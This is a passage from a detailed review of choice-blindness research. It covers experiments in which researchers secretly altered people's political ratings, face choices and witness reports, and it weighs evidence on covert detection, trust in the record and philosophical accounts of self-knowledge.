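| Ratings | Experiment 1, minutes later | Experiment 1, a week later | Experiment 2, minutes later | Experiment 2, a week later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
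| Unmanipulated | 11% | 12% | 13% | 17% |
| Corrected | 10% | 10% | 6% | 8% |
| Accepted | 73% | 41% | 67% | 47% |
| All manipulated | 43% | 26% | 36% | 27% |

The fairest comparison is between the first and last rows. The tablet moved a random selection of each person's ratings, so the manipulated and unmanipulated ratings should have been alike beforehand, and a later difference is evidence that the manipulation had an effect. After a week, this difference was about 14 percentage points in the first experiment and 10 in the second.

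The comparison of accepted with corrected ratings shows a much larger difference, but which ratings people accepted was not random. In the first experiment, participants' average confidence was 70 out of 100 in the ratings they later corrected and 56 in those they accepted. Weakly held attitudes probably change more even without the trick, and a mild rating needs only a small change to cross the midline. The corrected ratings are therefore a poor guide to how the accepted ones would have changed without the trick.

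The unmanipulated ratings put an upper limit on how much this could matter. In the first experiment, 12% of them crossed the midline within a week. Participants accepted about half of the manipulated ratings, so even if every ordinary change of mind had fallen in that half, only about 23% of the accepted ratings would have crossed without the manipulation. 41% actually crossed. The same calculation for the second experiment gives 34%, but 47% crossed.

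Strandberg and colleagues compare their results with a canvassing experiment by Broockman and Kalla, in which a ten-minute doorstep conversation changed attitudes towards transgender people by around 10 points out of 100. Over all manipulated ratings, the effect after a week was smaller, at about 5 to 7 mm. It looks at least as large as the canvassing effect if we count only the ratings people accepted, which were still 10 to 20 mm from their original positions, and leave out the half that people corrected.

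The researchers suggest that accepted ratings ended up where they did because participants had two records of their attitude, a trace of the original answer and the false one, and settled somewhere in between. The numbers fit this quite well. In the first experiment, original ratings averaged 23 mm from the midline and false ones about 25 mm on the other side, a distance of 48 mm, and accepted ratings shifted by about half of that within minutes. However, the same average could result if some participants fully adopted the false answer and others went back to their original one.

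Over the following week, participants shifted somewhat back toward their original attitudes. They may have forgotten the false answer, or their friends, families and usual news sources may have influenced them to return to their earlier views. Strandberg and colleagues mention both possibilities but did not test either.

### What giving reasons adds

The other main finding is that accepted ratings moved further when participants had explained them. With both experiments combined, the shift within minutes was about 20 mm if participants had only confirmed the rating and 30 mm if they had also given reasons. After a week, the shifts were about 10 and 20 mm. This would fit Bem's self-perception theory, since someone who has argued for a policy has more evidence that they support it than someone who has only read out a number.

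The evidence is weaker across all the manipulated ratings, where asking for reasons added 3.0 mm to the initial shift in the first experiment and 3.4 mm in the second. Neither increase was statistically significant (*p* = 0.23 and 0.085). Among accepted ratings alone, asking for reasons added 9.6 and 10.5 mm, and both increases were significant (*p* = 0.004 and 0.029).

Participants were randomly assigned to give reasons or not, but the comparison of accepted ratings may still be biased, because giving reasons may have changed which ratings people accepted. Those who gave reasons corrected 53% of the manipulated ratings in the first experiment and 56% in the second, compared with 44% and 46% for the others. Perhaps some people started to explain the false answer, realised that they disagreed with it and changed it. These people would tend to have firmer attitudes, which would not have shifted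 far anyway. Excluding their corrected ratings would raise the average shift among accepted ratings even if giving reasons had no effect on anyone's attitude.

A rough calculation shows how large this distortion could be. In the first experiment, participants who only confirmed their ratings accepted 56 of every 100 manipulated ratings, and the accepted ratings moved by about 20 mm on average. Participants who gave reasons accepted 47 of every 100. Suppose the nine extra ratings they corrected would not have moved at all. Removing nine such ratings from the 56 would raise the average shift from 20 to about 24 mm, which is still less than the actual average of 29 mm among participants who gave reasons.

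So this kind of sorting probably explains less than half of the extra shift. The combined estimate from both experiments was 9.8 mm, with a 95% interval from 3.4 to 16.1 mm. Subtracting 4 mm for sorting leaves about 6 mm, but it also puts the lower end of the interval slightly below zero. Giving reasons for a false answer probably does strengthen its effect, though the evidence is weaker than the significance tests on accepted ratings suggest.

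In the second experiment, participants' explanations lasted between 36 and 255 seconds, but for the false ratings they accepted, longer explanations did not visibly shift their views further. We might expect them to if arguing for the false answer is what changes people's views. In his thesis, Strandberg suggests that most of the effect may come from committing to the position aloud. But participants who gave no reasons also had to say aloud whether they agreed with the statement, so that kind of commitment cannot explain the whole difference between the groups.

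When people corrected a rating, those who took longer before moving on shifted further towards the false answer, even though they had rejected it. Strandberg and colleagues had the impression that these participants often began to argue for the false position and then backtracked. It is also possible that people with less settled attitudes took longer to decide and would have shifted more anyway.

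The second experiment included the Cognitive Reflection Test, three short puzzles with tempting wrong answers. People with higher scores corrected more ratings, but neither test scores nor political involvement predicted how far people's attitudes shifted. Taya and colleagues had found no relation between scores on the same test and noticing swapped faces, but they had only 32 participants.

Another experiment found an effect after a week on how people rated their own symptoms, which they might be expected to know directly. Cochran (2015), in *Consequences of Choice Blindness on Memory*, describes how Merckelbach and colleagues had people rate how often they experienced 90 psychological symptoms, such as recurring unpleasant thoughts. The experimenters moved two of each person's ratings by two points on a five-point scale, so that "occasionally" could become "all the time", and then asked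 about them. Sixty-three percent of participants accepted both changes. A week later, they still rated the altered symptoms higher than the unaltered ones, while people who had rejected the changes showed no such difference.

### Remembering the wrong choice

A person who gives the false answer again a week later may have come to believe it, or may only remember saying it. Pärnamets, Hall and Johansson (2015) tested what people remember after a swap in *Memory distortions resulting from a choice blindness task*. They showed 37 students 36 pairs of faces on a screen, asked them to choose one face from each pair, and swapped the chosen face for the other in eight of the pairs. The students clicked on the feature that had decided their choice, such as the eyes or the mouth, instead of explaining it, or clicked a button to report that they preferred the other face. They used that button for 63%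 of the swaps.

After 15 minutes on another task, the students saw one face from each pair beside a digitally blended lookalike. They had to pick the face they had seen before and then say whether they had originally chosen it.

Participants recognised the faces around 90% of the time, whether or not there had been a swap and whether or not they had noticed it. But they were much worse at remembering which face they had chosen. They identified their choice correctly for 78% of the unmanipulated pairs and 62% of the manipulated ones. Among the manipulated pairs, the figure was 44% for swaps they had missed and 73% for those they had noticed.

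Pärnamets and colleagues point out that 44% is worse than guessing, but with only about 110 such trials, it is not reliably below 50%. The students may also have been more likely to miss a swap when they were already unsure which face they had picked, so part of the gap between 44% and 73% could have existed before the swap. The drop from 78% to 62% does not have this problem, because it includes every swap and the program swapped pairs at random.

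This could help explain why people choose the wrong face again, since someone who remembers choosing it has a reason to think they like it. But a student who had come to like the face after the swap might instead conclude that they must have picked it. The experiment measured only memory, so we can't tell from it whether the memory or the preference came first.

False memories of a choice can also affect what people remember about the options. Cochran recounts an experiment by Henkel and Mather in which people chose between pairs of options, such as two cars with different good and bad features. A week later, the experimenters reminded them of their choices, sometimes falsely. When participants then matched features to options, they assigned more of the good ones to the option they had been told they chose. They did this even with features that had appeared in neither description.

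Not every experiment has found that false feedback damages memory. In Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach's *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur* (2014), people recalled their numerical ratings of faces just as accurately after receiving false ones, according to Pärnamets and colleagues.

### Altered witness reports

A witness's memory can be checked against what happened, whereas we have only a person's word for their preferences and attitudes. Psychologists have also known for decades that misleading information can distort memory. Several researchers have therefore used the swap to give witnesses false versions of their own reports.

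Stille, Norin and Sikström (2017), in *Self-delivered misinformation*, showed 54 people a four-minute film of a kidnapping. Participants rated their agreement with 20 statements about it, such as "The older man wears glasses". The experimenters secretly used a sticker to change three of each person's answers, discussed those answers with the participant, and then gave out a second questionnaire about the film.

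Participants corrected 61% of the altered answers. Of the answers they accepted, 68% changed in the direction of the false version on the second questionnaire, while only 19% of the unaltered answers changed at all. This again compares only the accepted answers with all the unaltered ones. The sample sizes in the paper imply that the main analysis covered 92 altered answers, of which participants had accepted 40. About 27 of these moved towards the false version, so even if none of the corrected answers moved, about 29% of all the altered answers did.

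The remaining difference between 29% and 19% is much less striking, though it is a cautious estimate because the 19% includes changes in any direction. Stille and colleagues also counted a change from "no" to "don't know" as a move towards a false "yes", so some of these people may have become uncertain without adopting the false memory. The second questionnaire came straight after the discussion, so the result is little evidence of how long the change lasts.

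Line-ups have given mixed results. In experiments by Sagana and colleagues, participants watched a film of a staged crime, picked people out of a photo line-up and then received false feedback about whom they had picked. Almost nobody accepted it, so there was hardly any effect that could have lasted. A day later, only two of 37 participants made a different choice, and neither chose the person from the false feedback.

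A University of California group that included Cochran had more success in an online experiment published in 2016. Stille and colleagues report that 54% of the people who missed the change later picked a different suspect, and 57% of those picks matched the false feedback. So about 31% of the people who missed the change went on to choose the suspect they had supposedly identified. The group called the effect "memory blindness", which Scientific American's *Do You Suffer from Memory Blindness?* explains as failing to recognise our own memories.

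Cochran's thesis raises some doubt about whether it matters that people think the false report is their own. In the experiment, 180 students watched a slideshow of a theft and answered ten questions about it, such as how tall the thief was, on 15-point scales. After filling out some personality questionnaires, they saw their answers again, but Cochran had moved three of them, chosen at random, by four points. Half of the students believed the answers were their own, and the other half believed they were another participant's.

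When the students answered the questions again, their answers to the altered questions had moved about one point towards the false version, while the others had not moved in either direction. The shift was about the same whether the altered answers had been presented as the student's own or as someone else's. By another measure, which ignored the direction of the change, it was larger when they seemed to come from someone else. Cochran suggests that some students recognised that the answers were not the ones they had given, which would protect only those told the answers were their own. Because answers attributed to someone else also misled students, reading the false detail may be enough to produce the effect, without choice blindness.

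The political experiments did not include a group that discussed the same false ratings as a stranger's opinions, so we don't know how much of the shift came from participants thinking the answers were their own. The face experiments offer a similar comparison, because some people knowingly held the photograph they had rejected, and the swap seemed to have an effect of its own.

Cochran, Greenspan and colleagues (2018), in *(Choice) Blind Justice*, connect this research with the case of a woman who survived a shooting at a campsite in Oregon in 2003. In hospital, she failed to pick the suspect from a photo line-up, but she identified him as the gunman when police asked her leading questions. Over a month later, after again failing to pick him out, she did not remember that interview. She then reviewed her answers from it and came to believe he was the gunman. At the trial, she said she had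 always known it was him. The court convicted him, but prosecutors dropped the charges in 2014 after an appeal.

Cochran and colleagues suggest this can be seen as an example of choice blindness. The resemblance is only partial, because the police had shaped her answers with their questions and nobody altered them afterwards. By the time she read them, she could not remember giving them, so she had nothing to compare them with.

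## Whether people notice the swap and keep quiet

Detection rates depend on what people say, so someone who saw that the photograph was wrong but praised the woman's eyes anyway would count as choice blind. Researchers call it covert detection when someone notices the swap during the trial but doesn't report it.

If participants often notice the swap and keep quiet, these experiments show less about self-knowledge than about how people behave in experiments. Their explanations would also need a different interpretation, because someone who knows the photograph is wrong and makes up a reason for choosing it is playing along, not confabulating.

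Some people may notice the swap but keep quiet because they find it awkward to accuse the experimenter of a mistake, or because they assume that the wrong picture is part of the task. Others may only partly notice. They feel that the picture is wrong, but decide that they must have misremembered and accept it, and they may go on to believe that they chose it.

### The defence from the debriefing

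In their report on the moral survey, Hall and colleagues reply for the Lund group that participants could easily have objected, both during the survey and in the interview afterwards. They argue that the interview's last question, if anything, encourages people to claim falsely that they noticed, because a person who has just learned that they argued against their own opinion can save face by saying they suspected something. They also say that people who missed the swap are clearly surprised and curious when they hear about it, and that people hiding what they had noticed would hardly act surprised.

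The wish to save face could also lead people to hide that they noticed. Someone who noticed the reversal and argued for it anyway would have to admit making up an argument in front of the experimenter. The surprise is also only an impression from earlier experiments. Hall and colleagues did not have it rated by someone who didn't know which participants had objected.

The small number of people who first reported the swap in the later interview is better evidence that politeness kept few people quiet. Among people who rated current issues, the interview added only 1.4 percentage points to the detection rate. Once the experimenter had explained the trick, people no longer had a reason to stay silent out of politeness, so more of them should have spoken up if that had been what stopped them.

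### Photographs on a screen

Grassi and colleagues, at the University of Tübingen in Germany, designed their experiments to look for covert detection. In the first, the one with colour photographs, 41 participants saw thirty pairs and guessed which photograph in each pair had scored higher in a photography contest. On sixteen trials, they also rated the beauty of the photograph they had picked and their confidence in the choice. They then looked at a cross for two and a half seconds and at a single photograph for five seconds, before explaining their choice. On eight of these sixteen trials, the single photograph was the one they had not picked.

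Afterwards, the experimenter asked participants whether they had noticed anything special, then explained the swaps. Participants filled in a questionnaire and marked the pairs they thought had been swapped on a sheet showing all thirty pairs in a new order.

Participants reported 56.4% of the swaps at once. Excluding five ambiguous remarks, that left 138 unreported swaps, and participants later marked 115 of them (83%) on the sheet. On average they wrongly marked fewer than one of the 22 unswapped pairs, so they were not just guessing.

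Ten people mentioned none of their eight swaps when explaining their choices, but later marked an average of 6.7 of them. Nine said they had thought the wrong photographs were part of the experiment, and eight said they had given reasons for choosing them. One had visibly reacted to the first two swaps, with remarks such as "Huh? I did not choose that", and then explained the choice as if nothing had happened. In 2005, the Lund group accepted any sign of noticing during the trial, so they would have counted this as a detection. Grassi and colleagues coded only the explanations, so the two groups would sometimes disagree about which detections were covert.

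Of the 13 people who had reported only some of their swaps and explained their silence, 11 had thought they might have pressed the wrong key, and 7 had suspected a fault in the experiment. They could give more than one reason.

Grassi and colleagues acknowledge that people may work out afterwards which trials were swapped, so marking a swapped pair on the sheet does not prove that someone noticed the swap at the time. The low rate of false picks does not rule this out. Suppose a man picks a photograph of a lighthouse, sees a harbour instead and explains why he chose it without noticing the swap. Later, he learns about the swaps and sees both photographs on the sheet. He remembers talking about the harbour but thinks the lighthouse is obviously better, so he marks the pair. He would rarely mark an unswapped pair, because the photograph he remembers explaining is also the one he thinks better.

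The open question avoids this problem, because participants answered it before they learned about the swaps. Thirty of the 41 mentioned the wrong photographs, though most of them must have already objected to at least one. The answers of the ten silent people matter more. At least three of them mentioned the wrong photographs, so they had clearly noticed and kept quiet. One said, "From time to time I was shown the wrong picture". Only one of the ten has a recorded answer that doesn't mention the swaps, although the recordings are missing for some of the others.

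### Faces on a screen

The second experiment used black-and-white photographs of women's faces, as in most of the Lund studies, and 23 people chose the more attractive face in each pair. They reported 59.8% of the swaps at once, much as before. But they later identified only 20 of the 68 remaining swaps (29%), and they wrongly picked more unswapped pairs.

The 29% is probably too low as an estimate of covert detection, because participants identified only 53% of the swaps they had reported aloud. They also picked about 9% of the unswapped pairs. If they picked silently noticed swaps at the first rate and unnoticed ones at the second, they must have noticed roughly 47% of the unreported swaps to reach 29% overall. This estimate would be too high if people worked out some of the swaps afterwards, and too low if saying something aloud makes it easier to remember.

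This experiment also weakens the defence from the debriefing. All but one of the 23 participants had objected aloud to at least one swap, but when the experimenter later asked whether they had noticed anything special, only 11 of the 20 who answered mentioned a swap. At least eight people therefore left out an objection they had already made to the experimenter. They may have seen no need to repeat it, but this shows that failing to mention a swap in answer to an open question is poor evidence that someone didn't notice it. A similar question in the 2005 experiment had produced only one detection.

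### What pupils can show

People's pupils widen when they are surprised, and Grassi and colleagues measured participants' pupils during the five seconds before each explanation. If participants had not noticed the swaps they failed to report, their pupils should have responded as they did after genuine choices.

| How participants reported the swap | Extra dilation, photographs | Extra dilation, faces |
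|---|---|---|
| At once | 0.65 | 0.52 |
| Only afterwards | 0.53 | 0.85 |
| Never | 0.25 (not significant) | 0.53 |

The figures compare swaps with genuine choices, in standardised units. With the colour photographs, pupils widened almost as much for swaps people identified only afterwards as for those they reported at once. They also widened most for the earliest swaps, which people were least likely to report.

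The result for swaps that people never reported is much less certain, because only 16 such trials, from 11 people, had usable recordings. The 95% interval runs from −0.11 to 0.61, so these swaps may have had no effect on the pupils or nearly as much effect as the swaps people reported.

With faces, pupils did widen reliably for swaps that participants never reported. Perhaps people noticed these swaps and later forgot which faces were involved. But if pupils can react to a swap without the person ever becoming aware of it, dilation cannot show that someone noticed a swap. Mental effort also widens the pupils, and participants who noticed nothing may still find it harder to explain choosing a picture they had turned down.

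The Lund group had used the same measure before. Pärnamets's doctoral thesis, *Observing and manipulating preferences in real time* (2015), compared pupil dilation and eye movements for detected and undetected swaps, and reported objective markers of detection. Researchers disagree about what a later paper by Pärnamets and others (2023) found. According to Vogel, pupils hardly differed between missed swaps and genuine choices, which clearly counts against covert detection. According to Grassi and colleagues, pupils were wider for missed swaps than for genuine choices, though not as wide as for detected swaps. We would expect an intermediate average if some participants had silently noticed and others had not, but a weak reaction in everyone could also produce it.

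Brain scans are similarly ambiguous. Vogel scanned 57 people while they chose between faces. They showed extra activity in regions associated with monitoring errors and rewards when they reported a swap, but not when they missed one. When they silently explained their choices, though, regions associated with understanding other minds and with checking memories against reality were more active for missed swaps than for genuine choices. Vogel suggests that people's true memories conflicted with their false beliefs about what they had chosen. But people who knew the face was wrong and were thinking of something to say might show the same pattern.

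### Whether the evidence is conclusive

Grassi and colleagues call their evidence of covert detection "conclusive" and say it casts doubt on the general validity of choice blindness. The evidence is nearly conclusive for the photographs they used. Some people plainly noticed swaps and said nothing, and the sheet, the questionnaire and the pupil measurements all suggest that this was common. How common is less clear, and the evidence only partly supports their doubt about choice blindness in general.

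Their figure of up to 80% of participants withholding reports includes everyone in the first experiment who left at least one of their eight swaps unreported (33 of 41 people), even someone who reported the other seven. They also estimate that 65.5% of unreported swaps across both experiments were covert detections, but this average combines 83% for photographs with 29% for faces, and two thirds of the trials used photographs.

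A participant who catches the fourth of eight swaps may think back and realise that the first three were wrong as well. Only 10 of the 41 people reported the first swap at the time. Later, 31 marked it on the sheet, but by then they had seen seven more and heard about the trick.

People can also blame a mismatch on a computer more easily than on a printed photograph. Grassi and colleagues accept that their results may not fully apply to experiments with sleight of hand, though they see no reason why covert detection should happen only in computer experiments.

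The people who chose between colour photographs were guessing what other people would like, so they could accept the other photograph as a reasonable guess without contradicting anything they knew about their own taste.

The table compares these results with earlier experiments. The last column gives the share of initially unreported swaps that participants later identified or said they had noticed.

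| Experiment | Reported at once | Share of the rest reported later |
|---|---|---|
| Colour photographs, on screen | 56% | 83% |
| Faces, on screen | 60% | 29% |
| Faces, card trick (2005) | 13% | About 15% |
| Jam and tea | 14% | 7–8% |
| Moral principles | 34% | 16% |
| Current issues | 49% | 3% |

Part of the gap comes from how researchers asked. Grassi and colleagues gave everybody the sheet, while the 2005 experimenter went through the photographs only with those who said they had noticed something. Even so, the 83% is far from typical and comes from the pictures that were easiest to remember.

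### Testing for politeness

If people keep quiet to please the experimenter, those who are more eager to please should object less. Vogel lists several studies that found no relation between missing a swap and questionnaire scores for compliance or wanting to make a good impression. Grassi and colleagues describe these results as mixed. Such questionnaires measure general tendencies, and someone can let a small mistake pass without being unusually eager to please.

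*Choice blindness in autistic and non-autistic people* (Remington, White and colleagues, 2024) tested whether social pressure explains the silence. Earlier research had found that autistic people are less susceptible to such pressure, so they should object more often if it does. Sixteen autistic and 21 non-autistic adults chose between faces on a computer, which swapped a fifth of their choices. The two groups detected swaps at similar rates. According to the researchers' summary, they were also equally confident in their choices and justified them in much the same way. The autistic participants were more likely to change their minds when they saw the same pairs again.

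A sample of 37 people is too small to support Remington and colleagues' conclusion that social demands do not influence choice blindness. If detection rates varied between people as much as they did in the Tübingen experiment with faces, the margin of error on the difference between the groups would be nearly 20 percentage points either way, so a moderate effect of social pressure could easily go undetected. The comparison also tests only one motive for silence. Nine of the ten silent people in Tübingen thought the wrong photographs were part of the experiment, and an autistic participant could assume the same.

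### Telling people to look for swaps

Researchers can remove most motives for silence by telling people about the swaps and asking them to report any they see. Vogel describes an online experiment in which 200 people chose between faces and saw the wrong face on eight trials. Everyone could press a button to say they preferred the other face. The half who knew nothing about the swaps missed 58% of them. The other half, who knew to expect swaps and had instructions to detect them, still missed 24%.

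People in the second group had little reason to politely ignore a swap they noticed. Some may have been clicking through without looking, as people do online, but most of the 24% were probably failures to notice, or doubts too weak to act on.

The two figures also give a rough upper limit on how often the uninformed group noticed a swap and kept quiet. If the instructions made people more willing to report what they noticed but did not help them notice more, the uninformed group would have failed to notice 24% of the swaps and silently noticed another 34%, which is 59% of the swaps they did not report. The instructions must also have made people look more carefully, so the true share should be lower. This limit is compatible with the corrected estimate of 47% for faces in Tübingen, although one experiment took place online and the other in a laboratory.

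In both groups, people who missed a swap were more likely to choose the swapped-in face when they saw the pair again. Weak initial preferences could account for some of this, but a real change in preference would be hard to explain if people had been sure the face was wrong and kept quiet.

### Trusting the record

People who defer to the record have some sense of the mismatch, but they aren't hiding what they know. In *Choice blindness persists despite explicit instructions to detect false feedbacks*, Vogel, Johansson and colleagues (2022) sketch a model in which people weigh a sense that something is wrong against their belief that the feedback is reliable, and accept the swap when the belief is stronger.

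Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows why this can be reasonable. Suppose a participant has a feeling that the face is wrong. They would have that feeling after 90% of real swaps, but also after 5% of genuine choices, because memory is imperfect. They think that the experimenter shows the wrong face once in a thousand times. The probability that this face is wrong is then

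(0.9 × 0.001) / (0.9 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.999) ≈ 0.02

So the participant should conclude that they have probably misremembered. If they expected one face in ten to be wrong, the same feeling would make a swap about 67% likely, even though their memory and perception would be no different.

The online experiment fits this model in one respect. Among people who did not know about the swaps, those whose first swap came later were less likely to detect it, because each genuine choice they had seen gave them another reason to trust the display. The model also accounts for the people in Tübingen who thought they had pressed the wrong key, and for those in the moral survey who decided they must have misread the statement. The people in the moral survey still corrected their answers, however, even though they trusted the form.

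Nicolás Marchant and colleagues tested the effect of trust directly in *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness*. The paper is a registered report, meaning a journal reviewed the plan before seeing the results. In the first of three experiments, 77 students chose between faces on a computer, with swaps on the seventh, tenth and fourteenth trials. For most of them, a fake Windows error interrupted the task after the eighth trial. An actor playing a researcher came to fix it and behaved either confidently or as if he did not know what he was doing. The rest saw no error.

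Before the interruption, the groups detected similar numbers of swaps. On the next swap, 44% of those who had met the incompetent researcher objected, compared with 11% of those who had met the competent one and 13% of those who had met neither. By the last swap, the difference was no longer statistically significant.

In the second experiment, the same actor posed as another participant in the waiting room and either praised or criticised the laboratory. Five of the 20 people who heard the criticism objected to the first swap, compared with none of the 21 who heard the praise. The third experiment, run online with 442 people, varied only what a welcome message said about the research team's experience. People given the impression that the team was incompetent were again more likely to detect the first swap, though only slightly, and the effect disappeared on later swaps. These participants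 had no experimenter in the room to embarrass, so trust seems a better explanation than politeness.

Marchant and colleagues suggest that a swap produces an error signal of varying strength, and that people object only when it passes a threshold. If distrust lowers the threshold, distrustful people should also object more often to choices that were not swapped, and in the second and third experiments they did. In the second, the group that had heard the laboratory criticised wrongly rejected 2.9% of their genuine choices, compared with 0.4% in the other group.

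Signal detection theory, the framework that Marchant and colleagues borrow, separates the ability to tell swaps from genuine choices from the willingness to object. It measures the ability as

*d′* = *z*(share of swaps rejected) − *z*(share of genuine choices rejected)

where *z* converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations. By a rough calculation from the published rates, *d′* in the second experiment was about 1.1 for the group that had heard criticism and 1.2 for the group that had heard praise. The criticism seems to have made people readier to object without making them better at spotting swaps.

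In the first experiment, by contrast, people with the incompetent researcher objected to many more swaps but hardly any more genuine choices, so *d′* on the swap after the interruption was about 1.9, compared with 1.0 for the competent researcher. Watching someone struggle with the computer may have led them to check the faces more carefully. These estimates rest on very few events, and the 0.4% is a single mistaken objection in about 250 trials, but they suggest that distrust can affect both what people notice and what they do about it.

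Neither group of researchers can say how aware people are of a signal that stays below the threshold. A participant might consciously think "that's odd" and dismiss the thought, or might not think about it at all.

### Remembering the original answer

Someone who silently notices a swap must remember what they chose, so it matters whether people who miss swaps have lost that memory. In *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, 88 people rated how sympathetic they found twenty women's faces, on a scale from 1 to 10. They then saw ten of the faces again with their supposed ratings and wrote down reasons. Three of the ratings were wrong by three points. Participants objected to 40.5% of these. (The paper's abstract gives nearly the same figure as the share they missed, but the results section makes clear that it is the share they detected.)

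After some questionnaires, the experimenters said that some ratings had been altered and asked for the original ones. Participants recalled 46% of their ratings exactly, whether or not the rating had been altered. For altered ratings, their answers were within one point of the original 84.5% of the time and matched the false rating only 2.7% of the time. They recalled the exact original for 43% of the changes they had missed and 52% of the changes they had detected. That difference was not statistically significant, though the true gap could be as large as about 20 points.

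Many people who had let a false rating stand could therefore still give something close to the real one. We would expect this if they had silently noticed the change, but equally if they had never compared the displayed rating with their memory. That lack of comparison would explain how the long interviews about faces could raise detection so much. Participants may also have rated the faces again instead of recalling their first ratings, in which case the result shows that their opinions were stable but provides little evidence about memory.

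The false ratings did have some effect on memory. When people misremembered an altered rating, their answers tended to lean towards the false one. On average, their recalled ratings were about half a point from the original for altered ratings and a quarter of a point for the others. This happened whether or not they had objected, so even people who know a record is wrong may not be able to ignore it completely.

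### Silence about opinions

The experiments on silence, trust and memory all used faces or photographs, so nobody in them had to defend a moral or political opinion that they did not hold. People may have less motive to play along when the swap involves such an opinion. Someone who assumes that the wrong photograph is part of the task loses nothing by praising it, but it is odder to argue for government surveillance to a stranger while knowing that one has just opposed it.

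Political attitudes were still closer to the false answers a week later. Covert detection also explains this poorly, since people who had only played along would have had little reason to keep the view. Deference explains it better, because a person who decides that the form must be right has accepted that they hold the opinion. Deference could also explain why Argentine participants were less confident in the false answers they let stand, although covert detection would have the same effect.

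Researchers could test for deference just after people defend a reversed answer, before any debriefing, by asking them to write down their original answer and paying them if they get it right. People who were playing along would have a reason to give their original answer, while people who had deferred would give the reversed one. People who had never compared the two answers might give either, so the test would need a group that knew about the reversals in advance, as in Vogel's experiment with faces.

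## What the results show about beliefs and self-knowledge

Suppose a woman who opposes government surveillance accepts a reversed answer as her own and sincerely argues that the government should be allowed to monitor e-mail. She is wrong about the answer she gave a few minutes ago, but it is harder to say whether she is also wrong about what she thinks now.

On one reading, which philosophers call choice error, she still opposes surveillance and is mistaken about her own opinion. On another, choice change, she has come to support it, so she describes her present opinion correctly and is wrong only in thinking that she held it all along. The third reading, the inferential one, concerns how she arrived at her answer. People work out what they think from the evidence they have, on this view, and her evidence included the altered form. That could be true whether she changed her opinion or is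 mistaken about it.

### Whether the opinion has changed

The case for choice error is that nobody has given her an argument or a new fact about surveillance, so if her first answer expressed an opinion, she presumably still holds it. Some results fit this. Many people who accepted false ratings of faces could later give ratings close to their real ones, and the Argentine voters were less confident in the false answers they accepted.

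People's later answers are harder to explain as choice error. If people are only mistaken about what they think, they should return to their original answers on a new questionnaire when they can't see a record of their earlier ones. But people who had missed a swap of faces picked their original face again less than half the time, and many of the altered political answers people had accepted were still on the opposite side of the scale from the originals a week later.

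A defender of choice error can reply that people may repeat an answer without believing it. Vogel and colleagues list several possible causes of these later shifts. People may change their preference to remove a conflict with what they believe they chose, or they may remember an option better because they think they chose it. The brain may credit the wrong option with the value of the one they picked. Or people may repeat a choice they believe they made just to be consistent, even if their preference has not changed. Nobody has tested whether people who care more about consistency show larger shifts.

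The philosopher Dominic Lopes defends choice change as an explanation of the experiment with faces. He suggests that participants come to believe they chose the face in front of them, and that this belief gives them a new preference, which they then describe when they give their reasons. Supporters of this reading add that we normally take people's word for what they like. If someone prefers cinnamon-apple jam today and preferred grapefruit yesterday, we assume their taste has changed.

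This argument from ordinary trust is weaker inside the experiment. We take people's word about their tastes because we usually have no reason to doubt it, but here we know that somebody has just misinformed them about their own choice. The later choices are better evidence, but they don't show when the preference changed. Participants chose again only after they had explained the false choice, and explaining it may have changed their preference. What the woman says about her opinion could therefore be false when she starts to speak and become true while she is speaking. Vogel mentions a related idea from the philosopher Richard Moran, that people can make a false statement about themselves true by later acting on it.

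An experiment with pairs of people is the hardest result to reconcile with the idea that defending a swapped choice changes a person's own preferences. Vogel and colleagues showed each pair two photographs and asked them to agree on which person they would rather have as a flatmate. The researchers then swapped the photographs, and many pairs discussed and justified the wrong choice. When these pairs chose again together, they tended to pick the person they had supposedly agreed on. But when the members chose separately, their individual preferences had not changed.

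In this case, a belief about what the pair had decided seems to have lasted without any change in what either member liked. The same could be true of one person who repeats a false choice, but it need not be. A joint decision is poor evidence of what either member likes, because each may have given way to the other. A choice someone believes they made alone is much better evidence of their taste, so if people infer their preferences from their choices, it should affect their preferences more.

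Some people may not be wrong about their preferences. A blog post, *refining our understanding of choice* (2015), points out that liking and preferring are closely related, so someone asked why they preferred a dessert may answer with reasons for liking it. A person who enjoys both strawberry tart and cheesecake can praise either one truthfully. This would explain many of the remarks about jam and faces, especially when the preference was slight. The post questions whether the explanation works for moral choices, since people don't decide that lying is acceptable just for variety. But someone can see good points on both sides of the surveillance question, and the woman may have been listing points in favour of surveillance that she had always accepted.

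### Working out what one thinks

The inferential reading comes from Bem's self-perception theory. The philosopher Carruthers (2011) defends a broader version in *Knowledge of our own thoughts is just as interpretive*. He argues that we use the same mental faculty to work out our own thoughts and other people's. In his view, this faculty has no direct access to our beliefs, decisions or intentions, so we infer them from what we can perceive, which in our own case includes mental images and inner speech, the sentences we say silently to ourselves.

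Carruthers relies heavily on experiments in which people write essays against their own opinions. Students who oppose higher tuition fees, for instance, report weaker opposition after writing in favour of them, but only if they believe they wrote the essay freely. They seem to do this to feel better about having argued for something bad, and they use whichever way of feeling better comes first. If the experimenter first asks how much the issue matters, they call it unimportant, although they called it important weeks earlier. They then report as much opposition to the fees as ever.

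The essay alone does not seem to have changed participants' minds. Carruthers thinks that when they reach a question about fees, they try out possible answers, choose the one that feels right, and take it for their opinion. If they could observe their real belief directly, they would know that they were lying, which should make them feel worse.

This is a reason not to assume that a sincere answer reveals a new opinion the way a change in choice does. But it applies only indirectly to choice blindness. People who miss a swap don't think they have argued against their own views, so they have no resulting discomfort to relieve.

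*I Choose, Therefore I Like* describes an experiment by Sharot, Velasquez and Dolan in which people "chose" between options they could not see. Participants believed they were choosing between images shown too briefly to notice, but no real options were shown. They later gave higher ratings to the options they had supposedly chosen, but not when they thought a computer had made the choice. The supposed choice affected them only when they took it as evidence of their own taste.

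Johansson drew a similar conclusion in an interview with the podcast Social Science Bites. He said that people dislike being told what is right or wrong, but that an opinion is more likely to stick if they think it comes from themselves. In Cochran's theft experiment, altered answers misled witnesses equally whether the answers seemed to be their own or another participant's. This may not count against Johansson's view, because a stranger may be as good a witness to a thief's height as oneself but is a much worse guide to one's own opinions. If the inferential reading is right, thinking an answer is one's own should therefore matter more for attitudes than for facts about a crime. The political experiments did not test this.

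The main difficulty for the inferential reading is that people reject so many false answers. Participants in the week-long study corrected about half of the altered ratings, so they must have had some way to tell that the record was wrong. Carruthers can answer that they remembered marking the form, or that they silently said "no, I'm against that" and inferred their opinion from that sentence. This is possible, but a theory that can explain both accepting and rejecting a false answer needs to predict which will happen.

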